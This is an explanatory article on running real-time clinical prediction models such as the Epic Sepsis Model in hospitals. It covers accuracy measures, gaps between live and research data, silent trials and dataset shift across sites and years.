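# Running real-time clinical prediction models in hospitals: monitoring, recalibration and human oversight after launch

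## What does a live prediction model do in a hospital, and how is its accuracy measured?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that combines facts about a patient, such as age, diagnoses, vital signs and laboratory results, to estimate the chance that the patient has a condition or will soon develop it. Nurses have long calculated simple versions on paper. A real-time model automatically reads the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's live database of vital signs, laboratory results, orders and notes, and computes a new risk score for each patient every few minutes or every hour. When a score passes a set level, the software notifies staff.

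Hospitals use these models to predict general deterioration, readmission and crowding, but most published experience concerns sepsis, a disordered response to infection that damages the organs and is more often fatal when treatment is late. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were running the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the EHR vendor Epic Systems, according to company figures cited in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

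### From the record to the alert

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis, runs in the two emergency departments of UC San Diego Health. When a 70-year-old man arrives with a fever and a fast pulse, for example, an automatic admission message adds him to the list of active patients. Once an hour, the software pulls his vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medicines from the EHR, and COMPOSER uses them to calculate a risk score for the onset of sepsis within the next four hours. If his data differ too much from the model's training data, perhaps because someone mistyped a value, COMPOSER marks the case "indeterminate".

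The software then writes the score back into his record. If the score is above the alert threshold, nurses see a warning that he is at risk of severe sepsis, along with the main factors behind the score, but only when they open his chart. A nurse can silence the alert for 8 hours by replying that there is no suspected infection, or for 12 hours by replying that treatment is already under way or that a physician will be notified immediately. The team had set the threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases, and in earlier testing about one in five alerts at that level was correct. In the first five months, nurses received about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, and more than half the time they chose to notify the physician.

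A hospital can tell whether an alert was right only later, when it can assign an outcome label. At San Diego, a patient counts as septic if staff drew a blood culture and gave at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, and if a standard score of organ failure rose by two points or more around the same time. The label therefore cannot be assigned until several days after the alert. Wong and colleagues required two doses of antibiotics instead, so the same patient could count as a case in one evaluation and not in the other. Any label of this type also depends on what staff did. As Wong and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out patients with sepsis who never received cultures and antibiotics, so a correct alert that everyone ignored can be counted as false.

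Hospitals differ in when they run a model and how they show its score to staff. Epic's model recomputes its score every 15 minutes. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes a system at Duke University Hospital that updates hourly and displays patients in a separate web application. Stanford's *DEPLOYR* framework can instead run a model when a clinician clicks a particular button in the EHR. Pop-up windows are the most common way to deliver a score, according to the review *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026). Hospitals also use passive displays, ranked worklists, links to a set of recommended orders, and messages to a response team. Pop-ups interrupt staff, who can lose patience with them. Passive displays avoid this but are easy to overlook.

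### The stages of a model's life

In retrospective development, analysts fit the model to past patients' records with known outcomes and test it on records they held back. During a silent trial, the model runs on live data, but the hospital hides its output from the staff treating the patients. At launch, the hospital turns the alerts on. Until the hospital retires the model, someone monitors it: they keep comparing its scores with outcomes and checking the incoming data. Updating ranges from recalibration, which adjusts the output so that predicted risks match observed rates, to retraining, which re-estimates the model's internal weights on newer or local data.

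COMPOSER had gone through most of these stages by the time its developers published. Physicians reviewed its output in a silent trial, the alerts went live on 7 December 2022, and the team then checked sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the last stage, retirement, from the University of Wisconsin's health system. A model there predicted days of heavy crowding in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra physician. Patient numbers then grew and the hospital raised its everyday staffing, so nobody needed the forecast any more and the hospital retired the model, although it was still working properly.

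Published guidance covers the later stages least. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a review of 25 frameworks for introducing clinical AI, of which 84% dealt with planning and only 24% with improvement after deployment. But the work after launch has no fixed end, because patients, measurements and medical practice keep changing. For this reason, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no model can be permanently validated.

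### What one alert is worth

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 hospital patients, 30 (3%) develop sepsis. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the event whom the model flags. At a sensitivity of 60%, it flags 18 of the 30 and misses 12. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the event whom the model does not flag. At a specificity of 90%, it does not flag 873 of the 970 patients without sepsis and raises false alerts for the other 97.

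Staff therefore receive 115 alerts, of which 18 are true. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of alerts that are followed by the event, here 18/115, or 16%. Its inverse, the *number needed to evaluate* (NNE), is the number of alerts staff must assess to find one true case, here about 6.

Now move the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, to a hospital where 6% of patients develop sepsis.

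| Per 1,000 patients | 3% develop sepsis | 6% develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 30 | 60 |
| True alerts | 18 | 36 |
| False alerts | 97 | 94 |
| PPV | 16% | 28% |
| NNE | about 6 | about 4 |

The false alerts hardly change, because nearly everyone is free of sepsis in both hospitals, but the true ones double. The model has become a good deal more useful to the nurse without anyone having touched it. The general formula, which Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) set out in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, is

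$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{incidence}}{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{incidence}+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{incidence})}$$

When events are rare, small changes in specificity greatly affect the positive predictive value (PPV). With an incidence of 2% and a sensitivity of 99%, a fall in specificity from 99% to 96% cuts the PPV from about 66% to 33%.

Results from real hospitals are close to those in the worked example. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second Epic model silently on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays. At the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation, sensitivity was 62%, specificity was 87.6% and PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one.

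Romero-Brufau and colleagues point out that a PPV below 50%, generally unacceptable in an ordinary diagnostic test, may be tolerable when the event can kill and the check takes only a few minutes. The PPV a hospital can tolerate depends on how it weighs a needless assessment against a missed case. *Net benefit* includes that judgement by subtracting false alerts from true ones, with each false alert weighted by its harm relative to the benefit of a true one. If one true alert is worth nine false ones, the model in the example, with 18 true and 97 false alerts per 1,000 patients at 3% incidence, has a net benefit of 18 − 97/9, or about 7 true alerts per 1,000 patients. At 6% incidence, its net benefit is about 26 per 1,000.

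### Ranking, calibration and the Brier score

All of those figures are calculated at a single threshold. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers every threshold and measures discrimination, or how well the scores rank patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

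The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though the sickest patients would then appear safe. The division would, however, destroy the model's *calibration*. In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of patients given a risk of 10% have the event. The paper's test case, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, had an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women, but there were 23% more cancers than the sum of its probabilities implied.

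The *Brier score* combines the two properties. It is the average squared difference between each patient's predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A patient given a 20% risk of sepsis contributes a squared difference of 0.64 if they develop it and 0.04 if they stay well. Lower scores are better and 0 is perfect, but even a useless model can score low when the event is rare. A model that gives every patient the average risk scores 0.25 if half of them have the event, 0.09 if a tenth do, and 0.03 if 3% do, as in the sepsis example. Analysts therefore often report how much a model improves on this baseline.

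Specialists disagree about how much attention the AUROC deserves. Romero-Brufau and colleagues think it is misleading for early warning scores, and they compare two hypothetical scores to show why. The first has an AUROC of 0.93, and at a workable threshold it catches 85% of events and produces 16 alerts a day per 100 patients, with an NNE of 9. The second has an AUROC of 0.88 and catches 70% of events, but it produces only 6 alerts a day, with an NNE of 3. Van Calster and colleagues reply that the AUROC is a proper measure of ranking and misleads only people who want it to measure something else. They agree, however, that even a high AUROC does not show that a model is useful. Results from the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied support this. The Epic model ranked patients best at MetroHealth in Cleveland (AUROC 0.92) and less well at Oregon Health & Science University (0.85).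 Yet when the threshold at each site was set to catch 60% of cases, the PPV was higher in Oregon, 26% against 20%, because sepsis was more than three times as common among the patients there.

### One stay, many predictions

So far we have counted each patient once, but a model that runs every 15 minutes produces 288 scores in a three-day stay. Evaluators can assess accuracy per stay, usually by taking the patient's highest score and checking whether the event occurred. They can also assess it per prediction, by checking whether the event followed each score within a fixed time.

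A model's measured accuracy can depend on whether it is calculated per hospital stay or per prediction. Tuttle and colleagues calculated it both ways for the same patients and found an AUROC of 0.86 per stay and 0.62 per prediction. The PPV was 14.5% per stay but about 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

Much of the difference comes from hindsight. In the per-stay analysis, the researchers took the highest score from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and from the whole stay for everyone else. Clinicians cannot know at the time when those eight hours have begun. False alerts from earlier in a septic patient's stay are not counted. Patients without sepsis also had little time to trigger a false alert, because their median stay was under five hours, compared with nearly seven days for those with sepsis.

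Wong and colleagues found a smaller gap, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 per stay and 0.75 to 0.86 per prediction over a four-hour horizon. The two studies' figures are not strictly comparable, because Wong's four health systems had all tuned the model to their own patients, unlike the Boston hospitals, and the two teams pooled the predictions differently. Staff would have had to assess 24 to 69 alerts to find one case of sepsis within four hours, but only 4 to 8 to find one during the rest of the stay.

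In *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices*, Gadhoumi, Beltran and colleagues (2021) propose an even stricter test. They count an alarm as true only if it comes within a window in which staff can act on it, so an alarm a week early or seconds before a cardiac arrest counts as false.

The right count depends on what staff do with an alert. The per-stay figure is a fair guide if an alert puts the patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, but the per-prediction figure better reflects the workload if a nurse must walk to the bedside each time. Silencing repeat alerts reduces these visits but can also reduce accuracy. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance, probably because early false alarms had silenced later, correct ones.

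Measured accuracy also depends on which patients the evaluators exclude. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. The evaluation did not count them as misses, although the model gave no usable warning for any of them.

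### The vendor, the hospital and the clinician

Each of these numbers reflects someone's decision. The developer, often the EHR vendor, builds the model, chooses the outcome label used to train it and recommends settings. The hospital decides whether to turn it on, where to set the threshold, who receives the alerts and when to stop using it. The bedside clinician has a few minutes to judge an alert that is probably false. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, advises deciding before launch which of the three is accountable if the tool fails. Liao and colleagues hold that the health system is ultimately responsible for safe deployment. One reason is that hospitals can need different thresholds. In Wong and colleagues' study, catching 60% of sepsis cases would have required an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A vendor cannot work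 out that threshold without the hospital's own data, and a nurse cannot check it from a single alert.

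## Why can a model do worse on live data than it did in research?

Developers usually build and test a model on a research data warehouse, a separate database into which the hospital copies its records for analysis. By the time a researcher opens a patient's record there, nurses have finished charting, the laboratory has replaced provisional results with final ones, and billing staff have coded the diagnoses. A live model has to use the record while it is still incomplete, so its accuracy can drop on the first day, before patients or medical practice have changed. Accuracy can also seem to drop because the research test did not match how staff would use the model, for example if it counted correct predictions made after treatment had begun.

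### Records that are complete only afterwards

Most entries in a record have two times: the event time, when something happened, and the availability time, when staff or software could first read about it. *EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records. Staff took a patient's blood for thyroid and vitamin B12 tests 40 hours after admission, and the results arrived at 48 hours. A researcher who sorts the record by event time will give the model these results at hour 44, when a live model could not have had them. In the sample the team converted, 71% of timed entries became available later than the event they describe.

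Diagnoses are among the types of entry worst affected by backdating, where an entry carries a date earlier than the moment anyone could have read it. Yang and colleagues trained a model on histories with backdated diagnoses to predict a stand-in for death. Its AUROC was 0.965 on equally backdated test data, but 0.642 on the information available at the time. A second model, trained only on available information, reached 0.829 on the same realistic test. Backdating had inflated the research result and also produced a worse model, because the first model had learned to rely on entries that would be missing in use.

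The effect is smaller for test results. *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark for predicting emergency department diagnoses, also uses MIMIC-IV. Switching from event time to availability time removed 19% of radiology reports but under 3% of laboratory results. It lowered the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, from 0.546 to 0.512.

Sometimes nobody can recover the time when data were entered. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025), a practical guide, warns that if many entries are timestamped exactly on the hour, such as 08:00, the timestamp probably does not show when someone typed them in. It recommends moving such entries to the end of the period they belong to, such as the nursing shift, so that they never appear in the training data before someone had typed them in.

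### The Michigan measurement

Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, developed a way to measure how much a model's performance drops because of the live data supply, separately from the drop caused by changes over time. Their model predicts each day whether a patient at the University of Michigan's hospital will develop *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. It is a logistic regression with 8,070 yes-or-no inputs, and the team fitted it to 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017.

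The training data had passed through two databases before reaching the warehouse and arrived between a day and a week late. That was too slow for daily predictions, so the team built a second pipeline, with tables of medicines, vital signs and ward locations that lagged by no more than eight hours, the length of a nursing shift. The live system also identified inpatients from the hospital's census, because the warehouse used a code that can change during a stay.

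From July 2020 to June 2021, the live model scored 26,864 stays, and the team did not show clinicians the results. The AUROC was 0.767, compared with 0.778 for the same model on warehouse data from the year before. The two figures came from different years and different pipelines. To separate the effects of these two changes, the team later extracted the 2020–21 data again, this time from the warehouse.

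| Year | Pipeline | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Warehouse | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21 | Warehouse | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21 | Live | 0.767 | 0.189 |

Only the year differs between the top two rows, and only the pipeline differs between the bottom two. The gap of 0.011 therefore splits into

$$\underbrace{(0.778-0.783)}_{\text{time: }-0.005}+\underbrace{(0.783-0.767)}_{\text{pipeline: }+0.016}=0.011$$

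If anything, the model ranked patients slightly better in the second year, but the live pipeline worsened its ranking by more than that gain. These differences are small. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.033 to 0.056, which includes zero. With only 157 infections in one year and 188 in the next, the study could not establish that the live model ranked patients worse. Its method is more useful than its estimate, because any hospital with a data warehouse can repeat the comparison on its own model.

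The Brier score, for which lower is better, however, worsened by about 0.026, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Of that change, 0.023 came with the change of year and only 0.003 with the pipeline. The second year fell in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the hospital opened new units and patients moved through it differently. This seems to have harmed the model's calibration while leaving its ranking of patients intact. Both Brier scores are also poor in absolute terms. Infections occurred in 0.7% of stays, so giving every patient the average risk would score about 0.007. The team judged each patient by their highest daily score, and those scores were far too high to read as probabilities, although the paper calls the calibration "fair".

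To find out which live inputs were lowering performance, Ötles and colleagues took the first half of the live period and replaced one group of inputs at a time with the warehouse's version. Correcting the patients' past medicines raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. Correcting current medicines added 0.005, and correcting ward locations added 0.003. The live data on past medicines differed from the warehouse's, even though such records should no longer change, because the warehouse ran days behind and the live system had to piece together each patient's last 90 days from two sets of tables.

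Some of the discrepancies were programming faults. For instance, both pipelines received the same ward locations but processed them differently, which running the same code in both would fix. Other discrepancies arose because staff keep revising the record. Doctors cancel or change medication orders, and the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result. Better code can't fix that, so the team replaced medicines ordered with medicines given in the model's inputs, because those entries seldom change, though they arrive later.

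The live pipeline also failed to run on 10 of 356 days, and between mid-December and February a fault in the admissions and transfers feed delayed some of the data. Such failures barely change an annual AUROC, but they matter to the affected patients. In 46 stays, the live and warehouse scores differed by more than 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1, and 41 of those stays included many days when the pipeline did not run, usually more than seven.

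### Inputs that do not exist yet

Most of the inputs were obtainable at Michigan, but Wingert, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality*, had to drop nearly half of theirs. Their model, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), predicts whether a surgical patient will die in hospital. The research version used 58 inputs and had an AUROC of 0.925. However, each input needed its own real-time feed, and the system could support only a limited number. The code for the surgical procedure did not exist until after the operation. The patient's location before surgery was recorded unreliably, with some patients from a ward or intensive care listed as "perioperative".

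The live version used 32 inputs and had an AUROC of about 0.87, still better than the 0.81 for the physical status grade that anaesthetists routinely assign. Wingert and colleagues think the missing inputs probably explain the fall, but most of the inputs they removed were timestamps that had hardly affected the score. The patients had also changed. The research data included people having outpatient surgery, most of whom are at low risk and easy to rank, while the live model covered only adult inpatients at the larger of two hospitals, which treats sicker patients. Unlike the Michigan comparison, this one cannot separate the two causes.

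Incomplete inputs can change which model is best. In *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand*, Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) built two models at a London hospital trust to forecast how many planned surgical patients would need intensive care the next day. The simpler model used 31 routine inputs, while the fuller one used 38, including answers from the preoperative assessment. On past records, the fuller model was more accurate at the largest site, with a typical error of 0.98 beds against 1.10. In a three-week silent run, the simpler model was more accurate, with an error of 1.28 beds against 1.37. The assessment and booking forms were 85–95% complete in the past records but only 45–55% complete when the live forecasts were made. The silent run was short and covered only 81 intensive care admissions, but the missing forms offer a clear reason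 for the reversal.

### Scores that come after the diagnosis

Even with perfect data, a model can perform worse than expected if researchers tested it on an easier task than the one staff need done. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at noon, and the patient meets the formal criteria at one o'clock. A model that uses antibiotic orders as an input may raise its score at 12:15. A conventional evaluation will count this as predicting sepsis 45 minutes early, even though the doctor already suspected it. This is a form of *label leakage*, in which the inputs reflect clinicians' existing suspicion of the outcome the model is meant to predict.

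In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) evaluated the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which used antibiotics as a predictor. They took 77,582 stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and judged each stay by its highest score. They then repeated the analysis using only scores from before progressively earlier cut-offs. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that a clinician already suspected sepsis.

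| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. So for most of these patients, the usual practice of counting scores until the criteria are met includes scores from after a clinician had begun to act.

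Leakage explains only part of the last drop, because early predictions are harder for any model. Patients' records held a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. To estimate the effect of predicting earlier, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. So roughly 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 fall might have happened without leakage, which would leave about 0.06 due to its reliance on what clinicians had done. The counting method may have lowered the figures further. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, which gave them many chances to receive a high score, whereas half of those with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours.

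Later results are better. Wong and colleagues found that the second Epic model's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when they judged it against the moment of clinical recognition. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* shows that the result depends on the definition of sepsis and the kind of order used as the cutoff. Under two of three definitions, leaving out scores from after the orders for blood cultures and antibiotics did not lower the AUROC. Under one of those two, Sepsis-3, leaving out scores from after the first lactate order cut it to 0.75. A hospital should run this check on its own model, using its own definition of sepsis and more than one kind of order.

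Even a model with no leakage may be trained to predict the wrong moment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which many models are trained to predict. An alert four hours before the patient met that definition would therefore come three hours after the clinicians would have started treatment. The difference is probably smaller on a busy ward, though, because clinicians answering questions about sepsis are already looking for it.

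Measuring a model's performance per hospital stay is a similar mismatch when staff respond to single alerts. Tuttle and colleagues, who found a much lower AUROC per prediction than per stay in Boston, argue that the per-stay figure doesn't match any decision a clinician makes. Their per-prediction analysis started two hours after admission and checked each hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. The early hours matter a great deal, since 72% of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, and 13.6% of scores in the first two hours reached the alert threshold, compared with 2–3% later. Tuttle and colleagues concede that per-prediction results depend on the time windows the analyst picks.

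### How a hospital runs a silent trial

Running the model silently on live data lets a hospital find most of these problems before any nurse receives an alert. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list other names for this, such as "shadow evaluation", and see the shortage of such local evidence as a major gap. Few models reach this stage; Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, cite a 2025 review that found published accounts of only 56 prognostic models in use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, found that methods for silent testing vary and that formal guidance is lacking.

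One of the fullest recent accounts is *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). P-WIN predicts emergencies such as cardiac arrest and unplanned intubation in the intensive care unit of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. For 90 days in early 2026, it used 550 inputs to score every patient every half hour and stored the results on a research server, where clinicians could not see them.

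Each time the model runs, the software should log the time, the model version, the score and whether the score would have triggered an alert. It should also log every input exactly as it arrived and note which values were missing or out of date. Inputs are easy to overlook, but they can't be recovered later because the EHR overwrites old entries. Ötles and colleagues wished for a record of what the database had contained at every moment, and an input log provides one for the data the model uses. Analysts add the outcome labels later.

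A live model can run late or fail to get the data it needs. A typical P-WIN run took 8 minutes, and 98% finished within 15. Eighteen runs took more than 30 minutes, so the next run was due before they finished. Requests for data sometimes failed, and the software reused the most recent values it had. This keeps the scores coming, but a score based on old data can look current, so the log should record how often it happens.

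Analysts can check whether live and warehouse scores agree by repeating the Michigan comparison. They wait until the warehouse data have settled, which at Michigan mostly took 30 days from discharge, then extract the same patient-days and score them again. The two sets of scores at Michigan had a correlation of 0.9. The few patients whose live and warehouse scores are very different deserve individual review, since the Michigan team found the days when the pipeline had failed by reviewing such patients.

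Before the live test, Tweedy and colleagues set P-WIN's alert threshold at the level that had caught 80% of emergencies in older data. On live data, the model caught 73% of 99 emergencies between 1 and 24 hours ahead, with 0.21 alerts per patient per day, almost exactly the rate they had expected. The PPV was 12% per admission but 4% per alert, a gap that Tuttle and colleagues also found for sepsis. Of the methods the unit already used, an automated rule-based tool caught 39% of the emergencies and the staff's twice-daily huddles caught 23%, although the huddles were looking for a broader range of problems. A 12-input version of P-WIN caught 69%, which was not significantly worse than the full model, so a hospital with an unreliable data supply might well prefer it.

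P-WIN overestimated risk for high-risk patients and underestimated it for low-risk patients. Its developers accept this because they use only whether the risk crosses the threshold, but it would mislead a nurse who saw the risk as a percentage. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* adds net benefit and subgroup results to the list of checks.

How long a trial should last depends more on the number of events than on the number of weeks. With 99 emergencies, the confidence interval for P-WIN's sensitivity ran from 64% to 81%. A hospital that wanted about 100 cases of an infection as rare as Michigan's would need some 14,000 stays, or about six months at Michigan's size. For sepsis at the Boston rate of 3.3%, about 3,000 stays would be enough. Measuring performance in subgroups takes longer. P-WIN caught 83% of emergencies in white patients and 57% in Black patients.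 That difference is large enough to matter, but with so few events it was not statistically significant. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent trial of a length-of-stay model at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, with results for each month. Monthly results can also reveal a decline during the trial.

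Hospitals have no agreed standard for deciding whether a model is ready to launch. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a PPV of 60% might balance alert fatigue against better decisions, but P-WIN and both Epic models fall far below that. Tweedy and colleagues acknowledge that 4% per alert may be too low for alerts that interrupt staff, but suggest showing lower-risk scores on a passive display and sending notifications only for the highest. Each hospital therefore has to set its own limits, and should write them down before it sees the results. These might cover the share of runs that must finish on time, the largest acceptable difference between live and warehouse scores, the lowest acceptable PPV and the most alerts that staff can handle. For example, a 30-bed ward that can manage six extra assessments a day can handle 0.2 alerts per patient per day, which is about P-WIN's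 rate.

Some faults appear only after a silent trial has ended. Michigan's data feed broke down five months into the live period, so a 90-day trial would have missed it. A silent trial also can't show what staff will do with the scores. At UCLA, Wingert and colleagues later showed anaesthetists a live list of high-risk patients awaiting surgery, with a survey attached that had a 9.4% response rate. The anaesthetists who replied had assessed 260 cases and reported doing something extra for the patient in 35 of them. The team detected no change in mortality.

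## Why does accuracy differ between hospitals and change over the years?

After a hospital fixes its data feed, a silent trial measures how well a model works there in that year. The result may not hold at a nearby hospital, or at the same hospital five years later. The usual reason is *dataset shift*, any difference between the data developers used to build a model and the data it now receives. When the shift develops over time at one site, analysts call it *drift*.

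### Three kinds of dataset shift

A prediction model uses a patient's data, *x*, to predict an outcome, *y*, such as sepsis. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (2025) groups shifts in the data by which part of the link between *x* and *y* changes.

In a *covariate shift*, the patient mix, written p(x), changes. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.7 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. Women's share of the operations rose from 7.6% in 2013 to 11.5% in 2023, so a model fitted to the 2013 data was trained on relatively few women.

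In a *prior probability shift*, the event becomes more or less common, so p(y) changes. Among the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied, sepsis occurred in 2.2% of stays at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 7.1% at Oregon Health & Science University. This difference by itself raises the PPV in Oregon.

In a *concept shift*, the relation between predictors and event, written p(y|x), changes. Two patients with identical records then have different risks, depending on where or when they are treated. This can happen even between departments of the same hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared nine departments in one hospital. White cell counts, creatinine and C-reactive protein are routine signs of sepsis, but in some departments they did not distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it. Only lactate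 did so in all nine. In the emergency department, 95% of the variables had a statistically significant link with sepsis, compared with 38% in intensive care. Part of that difference may be due to the number of patients in each department, since smaller groups yield fewer significant results.

The three changes tend to occur together. If a hospital opens a cancer unit, for example, its patient mix changes, sepsis becomes more common, and an abnormal white cell count often reflects chemotherapy instead of infection.

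### When only the record changes

Staff can also measure or record similar patients differently. Van Calster and colleagues' 2023 paper on validation gives an example from 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, whom 40 clinicians examined at 19 hospitals. The share of women recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from zero to about 20%, depending on the clinician. The clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy, and some asked about it more thoroughly than others. A model that uses this input will give different risks to similar women.

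A model's predictions can get worse when a new hospital measures the same thing more carefully. A model fitted to hasty readings has learned how much weight to give readings of that quality, and that weight may be wrong for readings taken under a stricter protocol.

Changes in coding can affect every patient at once. In 2015, American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and the number of diagnosis codes rose from about 13,000 to 68,000. The 2025 study of temporal shifts used 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. The researchers trained a separate model on each year's data to predict death in hospital, then tested each model on all twelve years. The models did best on years from the same side of the coding change as their training data, even though the researchers had merged both sets of codes into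 broad chapters. The death rate stayed about the same throughout, so it can't explain the result.

The hospital's public data blur admission dates by up to a year, which may make the break look sharper than it was, but the conclusion held when the researchers grouped the data into three-year blocks. The models used only diagnosis and procedure codes, plus age, sex and ethnic group, so a sepsis model that relies mostly on vital signs and laboratory results should suffer less from such a change.

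Outcome labels change too. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, studied a German heart and diabetes centre where recorded delirium rose markedly as staff worked to recognise it better. The team concluded that many cases were missing from the older records, so it discarded all data from before 2017.

### The Epic Sepsis Model at different hospitals

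The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-documented case of one product performing differently across hospitals. Epic released version 1 in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. It was a logistic regression with the same fixed weights for every customer. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but in 2021 University of Michigan researchers published a test on nearly 40,000 hospital stays that found 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, with a PPV of 12%.

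The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes much of the gap to the outcome label. Epic had dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. The university's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a later comparison, which found that version 1 of the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

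Epic released version 2 in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it, and hospitals can fine-tune it on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues published the largest test of it in February 2026, covering 227,091 stays. Version 1 kept running silently, so both versions scored the same patients. Version 2 did better at every site and threshold. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its PPV from 7% to 14%.

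The new version's results still varied widely. Each threshold below is the one at which the model caught 60% of cases at that site, and the PPV is the value at that threshold.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Median length of stay, days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
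| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| AUROC per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold (0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| NNE for sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Wong and colleagues offer three explanations. The model probably detects sepsis that begins before admission more easily than sepsis that develops on a ward, and the two sites with the higher AUROCs had more cases that began in the emergency department. Michigan and Oregon supplied data only from large referral centres, whose patients are sicker and more complicated. Hospitals also differ in how fast they draw and process blood, so excluding early cases without a blood count affected Michigan most and presumably left it with a larger share of late, difficult cases.

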